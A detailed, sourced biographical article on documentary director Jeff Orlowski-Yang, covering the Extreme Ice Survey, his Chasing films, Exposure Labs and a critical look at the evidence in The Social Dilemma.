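# Jeff Orlowski-Yang, director of Chasing Ice, Chasing Coral and The Social Dilemma

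## Stanford, the Extreme Ice Survey and Exposure Labs

Jeff Orlowski-Yang is an American documentary director who lives in Boulder, Colorado. He is credited as Jeff Orlowski on his films up to 2020. *Chasing Ice* (2012) follows a photographer's attempt to record melting glaciers. *Chasing Coral* (2017) follows a similar attempt to record coral bleaching, in which corals under stress, mainly from warm water, lose their algae, turn white and may die. His best-known film, *The Social Dilemma* (2020), combines interviews with technology insiders and acted family scenes. It is about engagement-optimizing algorithms, which choose what each user sees to maximize the time and attention the user gives.

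### From photographs to film

Orlowski-Yang started with still photography. His father, a high school social studies teacher on Staten Island, set up a darkroom in the basement when his son was nine or ten. According to Stanford Magazine's profile *View Finder* (2026), "Tank Man", the 1989 picture from Tiananmen Square of a man facing a line of tanks, convinced him of the medium's power.

On September 11, 2001, he was in his last year at Stuyvesant High School, four blocks from the World Trade Center, and editor-in-chief of its student newspaper, the *Spectator*. He sent the paper's photographer and writers out to cover the attack while the towers were collapsing. Over the next weeks he led work on a 24-page commemorative issue, then decided it deserved readers beyond the school. He found a paper company and a printer, and persuaded the *New York Times* to carry the issue as an insert. On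 November 20, 830,000 copies went out to *Times* subscribers in the New York area. He was about seventeen, and arranging this distribution looks in hindsight like practice for the screening campaigns he later built around his films.

He arrived at Stanford University intending to be a photojournalist, which to him meant a neutral observer who records important events. His degree was in anthropology, according to a Sundance festival biography on the film site FilmBooster, but he also took every photography course he could and had a job scanning photographs for professors. Then, at a campus exhibition, he watched three students walk in, look around and leave without giving any picture more than a few seconds. He felt bad for the photographer and began to doubt that his own photographs would affect anyone if people looked at pictures so briefly.

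His housemate Jack Conte, who later founded the membership platform Patreon, had been trying for some time to recruit him as a cameraman for the Stanford Film Society, and now succeeded. Orlowski-Yang used the society's Panasonic video camera to shoot short films about a Polaroid camera that trapped people in its film and about a coin-operated human. This early fiction makes the scripted scenes in *The Social Dilemma* a little less surprising. He explained in Breck Film's *Filmmaker of the Month* that filmmaking won him over because it let him direct what the viewer experiences, which a photographer can't do in a gallery.

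### The Extreme Ice Survey

A mutual friend then put him in touch with James Balog, an environmental photographer who had spent some three decades on subjects such as gorillas, giant redwoods and erupting volcanoes, according to Potts and Endo (2009) in *Extreme Photography*. Balog had once been sceptical about climate change, according to von Zumwalt in *Catching Up with Jeff Orlowski*. Assignments to photograph ice for *The New Yorker* in 2005 and *National Geographic* in 2006 led him to a new project, but a single photograph can't show that a glacier is changing. By December 2006 he had decided to set up a network of automatic cameras that would stay beside the ice for years, according to *Extreme Ice Survey*, a page from Balog's own organisation, Earth Vision Institute. The Extreme Ice Survey put up its first 24 cameras in Alaska, Greenland, Iceland and Montana between March and July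 2007.

The survey used time-lapse photography. The team fixed each camera to one spot, and a timer took pictures at regular intervals. Played in sequence, the pictures made slow change visible. The team usually chose bedrock above the glacier, which gave a view over the ice's extent and flow, as a team member explained in Scientific American's *Extreme Ice Survey*. Bedrock also kept the camera still, so any change between frames was in the ice, snow or light. A solar panel charged the battery that ran the camera and timer, and someone had to travel back every few months or years to collect the images. The early units used Nikon D200 cameras (Nikon was a sponsor) and weighed 125 to 150 pounds or more, according to Fairley (2014), in *Nikon D200s Withstand -40 Degree Weather To Capture Epic Ice Calving*. Anchors and guy wires had to hold them in winds of up to 150 miles an hour.

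The cameras at first took one frame every hour of daylight, and later one every half hour. Accounts of the survey often give a figure of about 8,000 frames per camera per year. Fairley pairs this figure with the hourly rate, but a year has only around 4,400 hours of daylight. Climate Home News' *Arctic glacier melt caught on camera* pairs it with the half-hourly rate, which fits. At the hourly rate, a year of frames makes about three minutes of film at cinema speed.

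The National Snow and Ice Data Center in Boulder now holds the survey's 1.5 million images in its archive. File names normally give the region, the camera number, and the date and time to the second, according to the center's *Extreme Ice Survey Glacier Image Archive, 2007-2022, Technical Reference*. Where a camera malfunctioned, the name may give only a year or a range of years, and researchers can't work out how fast a glacier retreated from those images alone.

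The team needed sites that represented regional conditions and had scientific value, but were also photogenic and manageable to reach. Those criteria are sensible for a film or a lecture, but they don't produce a random sample. The sequences are therefore much better evidence of what happened at particular glaciers than of the average rate of change in the world's ice.

Published accounts give different sizes for the network, mostly because it kept growing and writers used numbers from different years. The often-repeated figure of 43 cameras at 24 sites dates from 2015, when it appeared in a conference abstract, *The Extreme Ice Survey, a Photographic Study of Glacial Retreat*. An earlier abstract, *Extreme Ice Survey* (2008), reports 27 cameras at 15 glaciers.

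| Date | Cameras | Locations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 2007 | 24 | not given | Earth Vision Institute |
| December 2008 | 27 | 15 glaciers | *Extreme Ice Survey* |
| January 2012 | 27 | 18 glaciers | Fairley |
| Launch of *Chasing Ice*, 2012 | 34 | 16 glaciers | Climate Home News |
| After February 2014 | 38 | not given | Scientific American |
| 2015 | 43 | 24 sites | *The Extreme Ice Survey, a Photographic Study of Glacial Retreat* |
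| Whole project | 72 | several dozen sites | Earth Vision Institute |

Stanford Magazine gives an undated figure of 28 cameras at 21 glaciers. The camera count would fit between 2008 and 2012, but no dated source from those years lists as many as 21 glaciers. The glacier counts are generally less reliable (they fall in 2012 while the number of cameras rises), perhaps because some people counted glaciers and others counted camera positions. The total of 72 covers every camera the team ever deployed, not the number running at once.

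### An unpaid week in Iceland

Balog offered Orlowski-Yang an unpaid week in Iceland as a general assistant who would also film the installation of the survey's first camera, at the Sólheimajökull glacier. Conte remembers him testing his snowshoes in the hallway at three in the morning. In Iceland he filmed Balog and a small team as they climbed ice and hauled lumber, power tools and a wooden mounting bracket through the wind. He also helped them bolt the camera to the lip of a cliff facing the glacier. According to Svavar Jónatansson, Balog's Icelandic field assistant, Orlowski-Yang had little experience but studied camera manuals closely and had several backup plans for every setback.

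*Stanford Magazine* places this trip in 2007, during Orlowski-Yang's senior year, but also lists him in the class of 2006. The year 2007 is secure, since Balog settled on the camera network only in December 2006, but it is unclear whether Orlowski-Yang was still a student. Exposure Labs' *Our Story* also describes him as a Stanford senior when he joined, and the magazine has him graduating afterwards. In an interview with the critic Jason Gorber, *How Chasing Time Captures Two Decades’ of Mentorship*, he recalled being "fresh out of or still in college". Most likely, "2006" marks the class he entered with, and he finished a year late. Someone who left high school in 2002 would normally belong to that class. This is an inference, though, and none of these accounts gives the date of his degree.

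After graduating, he kept working for Balog, moved to Boulder, where Balog lived, and travelled with him to install and repair cameras. For one job he rode a dog sled to a remote site to replace a timer. He paid his way by making marketing videos for Stanford friends' technology start-ups. Balog at first thought him "too green" to direct a film about the survey and gave in only after seeing a trailer Orlowski-Yang had cut over a weekend.

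He learned mostly by working beside Balog. He told Gorber that Balog would suggest framing a shot differently or point out another shot it would cut well with, and that several edits in *Chasing Ice* came from these remarks. The larger lesson was that he had a voice of his own, which went against the plan he had brought to Stanford. He came to believe this by watching Balog, a photojournalist he saw as "really an artist with a message". He names the primatologist Jane Goodall as a second mentor. He met her in high school, estimates that he has heard her lecture at least fifty times, and took from her the idea that her job is to move other people to act. Someone who has absorbed both lessons is no longer a neutral observer, and Orlowski-Yang broadly accepts the label "advocacy" for his films.

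The original survey ran for about fifteen years. *A Memoir for the World's Glaciers* (Thorsberg, 2025) reports that Balog's cancer diagnosis and rising costs ended it. Balog gave some cameras to other teams, and Orlowski-Yang filmed him taking down the one at Sólheimajökull. A successor project in Iceland relies partly on tourists, who place their cameras in fixed cradles on bronze monuments at two glaciers and upload the pictures to a shared archive. Earth Vision Institute intends the project to last at least a century.

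### Exposure Labs

Sources give either 2009 or 2012 as the founding date of Exposure Labs, Orlowski-Yang's film studio. The studio's own history supports 2012. By that account, he and the producer Larissa Rhodes set it up in response to audiences at *Chasing Ice* screenings who kept asking "What can I do?" Stanford Magazine also describes the production company as new in 2012. Since 2009 falls in the middle of the film's five-year production, that date may refer to a company he formed to make it, though this is a guess.

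Orlowski-Yang's personal biographies tend to call him the founder of Exposure Labs, while the studio says he co-founded it with Larissa Rhodes. Rhodes is head of original productions, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Larissa Rhodes*. She produced *Chasing Coral* and *The Social Dilemma* and was one of four producers of *Chasing Time* (2024), a short film about the end of the Extreme Ice Survey. The studio's history also lists Shirley Alfaro as a third co-leader.

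Unlike an ordinary production company, the studio runs an impact campaign for each feature, with organised screenings, teaching material and lobbying meant to change opinion or policy. For *Chasing Ice*, the staff made shortened versions and discussion guides, and toured the film through a single Ohio congressional district. For *Chasing Coral*, they ran four local campaigns, including one with independent breweries in Colorado, hoping to reach people in bars who would never attend an environmental event. *The Social Dilemma* came out during the pandemic, so the team held screenings online. They also wrote briefing material for policymakers.

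The studio later began to help other people's films. It started the Climate Story Lab with the British organisation Doc Society, and the first lab brought twelve storytelling teams together with funders, experts and organisers for five days in New York. The studio also built a library of climate films for advocacy groups to screen. Its first round of screening grants gave seven groups a total of $5,000.

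Exposure Labs now works "entirely through philanthropy", Orlowski-Yang told Breck Film. He argues that independent films have no easy path to profit, and that donated money lets the team take its time and tell a story as it thinks best, though with more risk. Five of the seven executive producers whom Exposure Labs lists for *Chasing Time* also appear among the studio's individual funders. Relying on donations for social change presumably affects the studio's incentives too, because it has to show that its films changed something, which is much harder to measure than ticket sales. This gives the studio a stake in its own reports of success.

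Orlowski-Yang has few confirmed credits outside his own features. He was a producer of *Frame by Frame* (2015), a documentary about Afghan photojournalists. Both the *Biography* on his website and his profile at Sundance Collab, the Sundance Institute's teaching site, list the credit. He also directed a virtual-reality companion to *Chasing Coral* (2017) and a 360-degree film for VICE, *Living with Jaguars* (2018). According to the *Biography*, he supports other filmmakers as an executive producer and mentor, but it gives no titles. The clearest example of his mentoring is Sarah Keo, who joined the studio as a production coordinator on *The Social Dilemma* and had never directed before she and Orlowski-Yang made *Chasing Time*.

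### Honours and current work

Orlowski-Yang's most prominent personal award came from the United Nations when he was about 33. In Nairobi on December 5, 2017, UN Environment (2017) named him one of six Champions of the Earth, its highest environmental honour, alongside Michelle Bachelet, then president of Chile, and a NASA team that had worked on the ozone layer. He won in the category "Inspiration and Action", for spreading environmental messages to a global audience. The lifetime achievement award, which some online accounts credit to him, went to Wang Wenbiao, a Chinese businessman who had worked against desertification.

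Almost two years earlier, he had become the first Sundance Institute | Discovery Impact Fellow. The Sundance Institute created the fellowship for a filmmaker whose work reflects the fragile and changing state of the planet and helps to protect it. Discovery Channel announced his selection at the Sundance festival on January 23, 2016, in a press release reproduced in Your Entertainment Corner's *Jeff Orlowski Named First Sundance Institute/Discovery Impact Fellow* (2016). Both honours reward the use of film for a cause, so they are good evidence of his standing among environmental and film institutions, but they don't measure the films' effect on people's opinions. He also serves on the boards of the environmental group Green 2.0 and of Netflix's Sustainability Advisory Group, according to Mountainfilm's *Jeff Orlowski-Yang*. Netflix released *Chasing Coral* and *The Social Dilemma*.

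In the winter of 2026 he and the studio were working on five new feature-length films, Stanford Magazine reported. He was reluctant to give details but said that the stories needed now are "of a completely different flavor." While the earlier films tried to expose problems, he said, the new ones will focus on solutions and on repairing people's relations with one another and with the natural world. He had already told Gorber in 2024 that the climate movement no longer needed more evidence of climate change but did need more people willing to join it.

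That would be a change of method for a director who made his name by showing people evidence, and so far there is nothing to judge it by. The Exposure Labs website mentions an "ambitious slate of films" in development but names none, and his Mountainfilm profile lists *Chasing Time* as his most recent work.

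## Chasing Ice, Chasing Coral and Chasing Time: the photographic record

Orlowski-Yang's three *Chasing* films follow people who photograph ice or coral as it disappears. He meant the first two to prove that climate change was happening. By the time he made the third, he thought that argument was over and that climate films needed to serve a different purpose.

### Winning the job on Chasing Ice

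Balog pitched a documentary about the Extreme Ice Survey to National Geographic's television division in 2007. Orlowski-Yang was sure he could direct it, but Balog hired industry veterans. Balog fired them a few months later for missing too many deadlines, according to Stanford Magazine. Orlowski-Yang then offered to work on spec and spent a weekend cutting a five-minute trailer, which changed Balog's mind. Balog watched it that Monday with his wife and his office manager, and it brought them to tears.

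Making the film was slower and less solitary than this account suggests. It took five years and many complete remakes, and experienced editors and producers joined along the way.

The survey's pictures had also already been the subject of *Extreme Ice*, a 2009 special in the PBS science series *NOVA*, which Earth Vision Institute lists among the survey's appearances. Orlowski-Yang mainly added Balog himself, a man in his late fifties with knees worn out by four decades of mountaineering, who says on camera that he was put here to do this work. Frilot's programme note on *Chasing Ice* for the Sundance festival likewise presented the film as the story of "a visionary artist".

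Orlowski-Yang's reason for building his films this way is that nobody wants a lecture. Preaching works in church, he told Gorber, because the people there have chosen to hear it. Basil Tsiokos, a senior programmer at the Sundance Institute, makes a similar point about audiences: films about big ideas can leave people cold, and a sympathetic central figure gets them to care about a subject they might otherwise avoid. (Oddly, it was Balog's lectures that gave the team the idea for the film. Orlowski-Yang recalls in *Chasing Time* that the response of those audiences convinced them.)

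With this approach, a viewer may leave *Chasing Ice* persuaded by Balog without understanding the evidence. Balog's own past as a climate sceptic reduces that risk a little.

### Eighteen days in Greenland

The best-known scene in *Chasing Ice* shows calving, when ice breaks off the front edge of a glacier. In May 2008 a helicopter left Orlowski-Yang, then 24, and Adam LeWinter, an engineer and scientist, on the tundra of western Greenland. They had a few tents, hundreds of pounds of camera equipment and enough food for the month until the helicopter was due back.

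Because nobody can predict when a large piece of ice will break off, the two men set up five cameras, recorded around the clock and slept in shifts. They watched one glacier first, then moved to the Ilulissat Glacier, which some accounts call Jakobshavn. EarthSky's *Largest glacier calving ever caught on film* confirms that both names refer to the same glacier.

On day 18, with all the cameras aimed at the ice, they heard a low rumble. Business Insider's *This Video Of The Largest Breakage Of Ice From A Glacier* gives the date as May 28. Over the next 75 minutes the glacier broke up along its whole three-mile face, and its front retreated a mile. About 7.4 cubic kilometres of ice fell into the sea. Guinness World Records' *Largest glacier calving filmed* recognises it as the longest and largest calving ever filmed. The entry is dated November 16, 2012, the day of the film's American release.

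These numbers roughly agree. Business Insider puts the height of the ice at about 3,000 feet, and a block that high, measuring three miles by one mile, has a volume of about 7.1 cubic kilometres. But only 300 to 400 feet of the ice stood above the water, where the cameras could record it, so the volume depends on an estimate of how far down the ice went.

The footage is excellent evidence that a very large piece of one glacier broke up in a little over an hour, but it doesn't prove that the climate is warming. A glacier that ends in the sea loses ice by calving even when its size is stable, because new ice flows down to replace what breaks off. Finding out whether the glacier is shrinking requires checking over a period of years whether its front returns to its old position. The footage also can't show how often such events happen or whether they have become more common, because the two men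 who filmed it went looking for a spectacular event and waited until they got one.

The survey's time-lapse series are less exciting to watch than the calving, but they are much better evidence on this point. *Chasing Time*, for example, compares the Columbia Glacier in 2008 and 2019. Pictures taken from a fixed position over so many years can show lasting retreat, at least at the place filmed.

Even a long series of photographs doesn't show why a glacier is shrinking. Warmer air, warmer seawater at its front or less snowfall could be the cause, and the pictures may look much the same in each case. Finding the cause requires climate science, which combines temperature records, ice measurements and models of the climate with and without human emissions. Measurements are also needed to establish the worldwide trend. Thorsberg reports that 2024 was the 37th year in a row in which the world's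 glaciers lost mass overall.

*Chasing Ice* premiered at Sundance in January 2012 and won the Excellence in Cinematography Award for U.S. documentaries (Sundance Institute, *2012 Sundance Film Festival*). Orlowski-Yang, who shot much of the film, said on accepting the award that "youthful brashness can take you a long way" (Most, 2012). The film later played in cinemas for 27 weeks. After its broadcast on the National Geographic Channel, it won the Emmy for Outstanding Nature Programming. The winners' list in the National Television Academy's *35th Annual News and Documentary Emmy Awards* credits Orlowski-Yang, Jerry Aronson, Paula DuPré Pesmen and two executive producers.

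*Chasing Ice* made the Oscar shortlist for best documentary feature, one of 15 films chosen from the 126 that qualified, according to the International Documentary Association's *Motion Picture Academy Announces Short List for Documentary Feature Category*. It wasn't nominated in that category, which von Zumwalt found curious in *Meet the Sundance-Supported Oscar Nominees*. Its only nomination was for the song "Before My Time", which lost to "Skyfall", according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences. That nomination went to the composer, J. Ralph, not to Orlowski-Yang.

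### Chasing Coral

For his second feature, Orlowski-Yang used the same method underwater. In *'Chasing Coral' Wins Sundance*, an email to fellow coral researchers, Mark Eakin, who worked at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, wrote that the team had combined time-lapse skills from the glacier work with new underwater technology (Eakin, 2017). Filming took three and a half years. The sequences show reefs crowded with life and then the same reefs after the coral has died.

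Zackery Rago became the film's central figure by accident. He was a recent college graduate who worked with a manufacturer of underwater camera equipment, presumably View Into the Blue, which the Peabody Awards' *The Best Stories of 2017* names as a partner in the production, along with The Ocean Agency. Rago told Stanford Magazine that he was "never even supposed to be on camera". But he loved coral, and he was diving every day to film colonies as they died. As the shoot went on, the film came to center on his account of how this affected him.

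The survey cameras in Chasing Ice were bolted to rock and could work unattended for months. In Chasing Coral, Rago had to go back to the dying coral day after day, so the film includes his experience of watching it die as well as the photographic record.

"It's not a science-first film," Orlowski-Yang told the Denver magazine *Westword* in 2017. He wanted the human story to hold people's attention, with only as much science as they needed to follow it.

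That is a reasonable way to make a film for a wide audience, but the sequences need more scientific support to serve as evidence. They show that particular corals turned white and died. They can't show that warm water was responsible, because other kinds of stress can also bleach coral, so researchers have to compare the pictures with water temperatures. They also can't show how far the damage extended. According to the Peabody citation, bleaching "affected 29 percent" of the Great Barrier Reef's shallow-water coral in 2016, a figure that has to come from surveys of the whole reef. The citation leaves unclear whether "affected" means bleached or killed, which matters because bleached coral can recover.

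*Chasing Coral* won the audience award for U.S. documentaries at Sundance in January 2017, according to the Sundance Institute's *2017 Sundance Film Festival Awards* (2017), and Netflix released it that July. It also won a Peabody Award and the Emmy for Outstanding Nature Documentary. Orlowski-Yang shared the Emmy with Rhodes and four executive producers, according to the National Television Academy's *39th Annual News and Documentary Emmy Awards* (2018). The film was also nominated for an Emmy for music and sound, but a film about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's Silk Road Ensemble won that award, according to National Television Academy records. *Chasing Coral* reached the Oscar documentary shortlist, according to Sundance Collab's *Film as Environmental Activism with Jeff Orlowski (CHASING CORAL)*, which mentions no nomination.

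The same profile says Orlowski-Yang "holds two Guinness Book World Records". These are evidently the records for the Greenland calving, as the longest and the largest, and Guinness names *Chasing Ice* as the holder. His personal honours are the United Nations award and the Discovery fellowship.

### Chasing Time

*Chasing Time* began in 2021 as a YouTube update of three to five minutes. Balog was about to take down the survey's last camera, and people kept asking Orlowski-Yang how Balog and the glaciers were doing. He asked Sarah Keo to direct it with him. While they were planning the film, he described the phone call in which Balog had told him about having cancer. In The Moveable Fest's *Hot Docs 2024 Interview* (2024), Keo recalled telling him that this was the story they needed to tell. The finished film follows Balog's illness alongside the loss of the ice.

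This put Orlowski-Yang in front of the camera, so he left decisions about how the film presented him to Keo, the editor Dave Wruck and the producers. Balog had less control, and the directors did their best to keep him "in the dark" about where the story was going. They interviewed him in Orlowski-Yang's living room with microphones but no cameras, so that he could talk more easily. Balog saw an early cut and was moved by it. Orlowski-Yang also wrote music for the film with the composer Mark Crawford.

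In the quiet removal scene, the men unlock the camera's housing, which 15 years of sunlight have bleached white. They check whether the camera has been working and find a picture from that morning. One of them describes a feeling of "Did we just make a mistake?" It's a fair question, because a photographic series becomes more valuable the longer it runs. The team had debated whether to leave a camera there. Orlowski-Yang told Gorber that maintaining it had been a physical, emotional and financial burden on Balog, who also wanted to leave no trace on the landscape. Balog stayed at the site after the filming was over and sobbed, but the directors left that out of the film.

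This camera was almost certainly at Sólheimajökull, in Iceland, although writers have placed it at three different glaciers. Stanford Magazine and Thorsberg both name Sólheimajökull, where the team had installed its first camera, and the film supports them by stating that the last camera stood "where the whole thing started". Gorber's introduction has the men returning to Jakobshavn, in Greenland, but Orlowski-Yang refers in the same interview to "this camera in Iceland". The Moveable Fest names Svínafell, also in Iceland. That version may come from publicity pictures, since Sierra's *"Chasing Time" Chronicles James Balog's Campaign to Document Glacier Loss* (2025) includes a film still of the Svínafellsjökull glacier.

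Sources also give different numbers of photographs. Exposure Labs says "more than one million", while Thorsberg writes of "many millions". The best figure is the archive's 1.5 million, which Earth Vision Institute also gives and which fits Exposure Labs' wording. At cinema speed, these would run for more than 17 hours, so the 40-minute film could show less than 4 percent of them even if every frame were a different survey photograph. The sequences on screen are therefore a selection, and checking them against the whole record requires the archive.

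The film is a tribute by a former assistant, and it doesn't test what Balog says. In the broadcast version, on PBS's *POV Shorts*, he says that the world has lost about 13 trillion tons of frozen water since 2005 and that this has raised the sea by more than two inches. That much water, spread over the whole ocean, would raise it by only about 1.4 inches. Seawater also expands as it warms, so he may have been quoting the total rise and attributing all of it to ice. His general point that melting ice is raising the sea still holds, but his time-lapse pictures can't be used to check either figure.

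*Chasing Time* premiered at the Hot Docs festival in Toronto in April 2024 and later played in Seattle on a double bill with *Chasing Ice*. PBS showed a 24-minute version in November 2025. The 40-minute director's cut was announced for World Glacier Day, March 21, 2026, but a listing for Exposure Labs' *Chasing Time* (2026) gives its YouTube release date as March 20. Schools and community groups that register can download either version for free public screenings, according to Exposure Labs' *CHASING TIME Educational & Community Screening Access*.

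American Documentary (2025), the producer of *POV Shorts*, announced that the longer cut of *Chasing Time* had reached the Oscar shortlist for documentary shorts. The shortlist had 15 films, out of 117 that qualified, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *98th Oscars Shortlists in 12 Award Categories Announced* (2025). The film is not among the five nominees in the Academy's *98th Oscars Nominations Announced* (2026), published on January 22, 2026.

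### "We're not trying to prove anything to the deniers anymore"

In 2024 Orlowski-Yang told Gorber why he says the climate movement no longer needs more evidence. When he started *Chasing Ice*, he said, the public was still debating the science and fewer people knew about the problem, so he and his colleagues concentrated on visual proof. He now considers the proof complete and no longer makes films to persuade the remaining deniers. He hoped instead that *Chasing Time* would bring in newcomers and encourage mentors. The film closes with a saying that climate work is a relay race in which each person runs a part and passes the baton.

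He also told Gorber that the film barely mentions climate change, perhaps in one sentence, but the phrase comes up five times in the version PBS showed. In that version, Balog says the survey "is really about evidence" and introduces the long time-lapse sequence near the end as "some visual evidence".

Whether he is right about what the movement needs depends on why people don't act. If most of them already accept that the climate is warming, another sequence of shrinking glaciers probably won't add much. One speaker in *Chasing Time* takes this view, saying "People know what they can do, but they don't do it," though neither the film nor the interview includes data to support the claim. Even if audiences no longer need convincing, researchers can still use a long photographic record of a glacier.

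## The Social Dilemma: insiders' testimony and acted scenes

Orlowski-Yang could photograph glaciers and reefs for *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, but he couldn't film the software that chooses posts for a social media feed, because it runs out of sight on company servers. *The Social Dilemma* instead uses interviews and acted family scenes, which don't provide the same kind of evidence as a time-lapse series.

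### From fossil fuels to social media

Orlowski-Yang came to the subject through friends. Many of his Stanford classmates had gone to work at Google, Facebook and Twitter, and he had almost done the same. In 2017 one college friend, Tristan Harris, was publicly warning that the industry designed its products to manipulate people. At first this "made no sense" to him, Orlowski-Yang recalled in Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021).

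Harris had been making the case since 2013, when he wrote a presentation at Google in which he asked whether designers were serving users' interests. Google created a job for him as a design ethicist, according to Brown in *'Social Dilemma'*. The presentation went viral inside the company and reached the chief executive's desk, but then "it just didn't go anywhere", Orlowski-Yang said in WNYC's *'The Social Dilemma'*. Harris later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for technology designed in the public's interest.

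Talks with Harris and the center led Orlowski-Yang to compare social media to oil, as he has done ever since. Harris calls social media "the climate change of culture". In Orlowski-Yang's version, oil let people travel faster and farther before its damage became clear, and the damage from free social media, which connected billions of people, is becoming clear now. He said in WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy* (2020) that both industries then had to choose between dealing with the harm and hiding it, and that both hid it.

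He also had a more personal reason. On tour with his climate films, he kept meeting people who denied the science, and he couldn't understand how they had got such different facts. Then he learned that Google completes the phrase "climate change is" differently for different people, depending partly on where they live and their past searches. He came to see social media as the problem underlying all the others, because people who don't share facts can't agree on solutions.

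The comparison works well for incentives, because in both industries a company can profit from a product while other people bear part of the harm. It is weaker on evidence, since climate scientists can tie warming to carbon dioxide more confidently than anyone can yet tie political division to feeds. Personalised feeds may have helped climate denial spread, but they didn't start it, because organised campaigns against climate science were under way in the 1990s, years before Facebook existed.

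### Two years of interviews

The team filmed The Social Dilemma in 2018 and 2019, according to the film's *FAQ*. They interviewed 21 experts, eight of them Stanford alumni, Stanford Magazine reported. About half had worked for Google, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or Pinterest. Tim Kendall had been Facebook's director of monetization and then president of Pinterest, and Justin Rosenstein had helped invent Facebook's "like" button. Aza Raskin had invented infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever a user nears the bottom of a page. The rest had mostly studied or criticised the industry from outside. They included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the addiction specialist Anna Lembke. Three of the 21 were the founders of the Center for Humane Technology.

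Finding insiders to interview was slow. Orlowski-Yang looked for people who had posted something mildly critical, then worked outwards through friends of friends. Many were nervous, and one interviewee mentions on camera spending about eight months talking to lawyers. He wanted former employees because the public had already heard the companies' account in advertising and before Congress. He also thought viewers would find engineers describing their own code more credible.

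Orlowski-Yang said in Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma* that he raised the money independently, turned down some he thought "might be questionable" and kept final cut. The film premiered at Sundance on January 26, 2020. The team revised it in March and April to add material on COVID-19, and Netflix released it on September 9.

The idea for the acted scenes came up in conversations with interviewees about a year into the work, Orlowski-Yang said in Westword's *The Social Dilemma Explores the Nightmare That Is Social Media*. Test screenings had been heavy going, with one expert after another talking. The scenes took months to write, and the writers had to change the story whenever the documentary's structure changed. Orlowski-Yang's models were *The Big Short*, in which celebrities interrupt the plot to explain finance, and Pixar's *Inside Out*, in which characters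 play the emotions in a girl's head. The climate films had each followed one real person, but here he and Rhodes chose a family because they wanted as many viewers as possible to recognise themselves.

### The argument, step by step

The film's argument begins with how Facebook, Google and Twitter make money. They charge most users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers, so revenue depends on how much attention they can sell. The film sums this up in the line "If you're not paying for the product, you are the product", which Orlowski-Yang nearly cut because people in the industry found it trite. He told Brown that to make more money, a sneaker company has to sell more sneakers and Facebook has to sell "more eyeballs". He had learned from Kendall that a company could raise an extra $100 million in a day or two by adjusting how many advertisements it showed.

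Each company then collects data on what a user clicks, watches and skips, and builds a statistical model to predict that user's behavior. Software tries out different posts, notifications and advertisements and keeps using the ones that work. Facebook at first showed posts in the order people wrote them. Orlowski-Yang explained that once Facebook let software choose the order, a user who had spent 28 minutes a day on the site might spend 34. Engineers could tell themselves that this was an improvement, because people presumably spend more time on things they like. Time was also easy to measure, and more of it brought in more advertising.

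Harris says the companies have three goals. Engagement means keeping people scrolling, growth means bringing them back and getting them to invite friends, and advertising means earning as much as possible while they are there. Orlowski-Yang experienced the growth goal himself when he gave up Facebook and the company sent him emails, then emails with photographs, then text messages, and eventually a picture of a former partner.

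The film traces three kinds of harm to this system. The first is addiction, a word Orlowski-Yang uses loosely. He said in TheWrap's *Twitter, Facebook ‘Designed’ to Exploit Brain Chemistry, ‘The Social Dilemma’ Director Says* (2020) that the word "is not the point", and that what matters is that companies designed the apps to bring people back. The second is damage to teenagers' mental health. Haidt cites American hospital admissions for self-harm, which rose after 2009 by 62 percent among girls aged 15 to 19 and by 189 percent among girls aged 10 to 14. The third is political division. If software shows each person whatever holds their attention, and anger holds attention well, then people end up angry and with different facts. Kendall says in the film that he fears civil war most. Orlowski-Yang doubted this at first but came to agree while editing.

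Orlowski-Yang told Mizuho's audience that the companies meant to increase users and revenue, and discovered along the way that negative emotions spread more easily than positive ones. He doesn't claim that they planned all of it.

### One actor as the algorithm

The acted story follows two teenagers, Ben and Isla, whose older sister, Cassandra, has no phone. Isla becomes depressed after someone mocks her appearance online. Ben bets his mother that he can go a week without his phone. In a control room behind the screen, three men, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, wonder where he has gone. They represent the engagement, growth and advertising goals. They win Ben back with a notification that his former girlfriend is seeing someone new, a tactic very close to what Facebook tried on Orlowski-Yang. Then they feed him videos from an invented movement, the "Extreme Center", until he goes to a rally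 and the police detain him.

These scenes quickly show that the testing never stops, is specific to one person, and does not depend on whether the result is good for Ben. The avatar of Ben in the control room also gives viewers a picture of the statistical model, which is hard to explain in words.

The film represents the ranking system as three people, played by Kartheiser, who talk, scheme and know what heartbreak is. A real ranking system estimates how likely a user is to click, comment or keep watching, and puts the most promising items first. It can detect that people open messages about former partners without any grasp of why they do. Orlowski-Yang himself told WNYC, when discussing the emails that lure people back, "that's not a person sitting there". The film also makes the harm look planned, though by his own account much of it was accidental. In *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights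 the problem with social media*, Barnet and Bossio (2020) called the control room simplistic as a metaphor and "a little creepy in its implications".

A more serious problem is that the family's story can't show what the makers claim it does. According to the film's FAQ, following the family lets viewers "see the different ways these platforms cause real-world harm", but the writers decided what would happen to Ben and Isla. A script can show how a feed might radicalise a boy. Research is needed to find out whether this happens, and to how many.

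### What the insiders could know

The interviews are much better evidence for some of the claims. Someone who ran Facebook's advertising business knows what the company measured and rewarded, and Raskin knows why he built infinite scroll. So many former employees agree about the companies' goals and methods that their testimony on these points is hard to dismiss, even though Orlowski-Yang went looking for critics.

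People who design a product don't necessarily know how strongly it affects its users, though. An engineer can report that a change raised the time users spent on the site, because the company measured that, but has no special knowledge of whether it made them more depressed or more hostile to the other party. Kendall's fear of civil war isn't evidence that one is likely. Self-harm did rise as smartphones spread, but many other things changed in those years, so the figures don't settle how much social media contributed.

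*The dilemma*, a page on the film campaign's website, gives further figures. A study of 5,000 people linked heavier social media use with worse self-reported health, but unhappy people may simply use social media more. An internal Facebook report found that 64 percent of people who joined extremist groups on the site did so because its algorithms had steered them there. The company's own finding is stronger evidence and a good reason to take the film's worry seriously, but it concerns recommendations of groups and leaves open how many of these people would have found such groups anyway.

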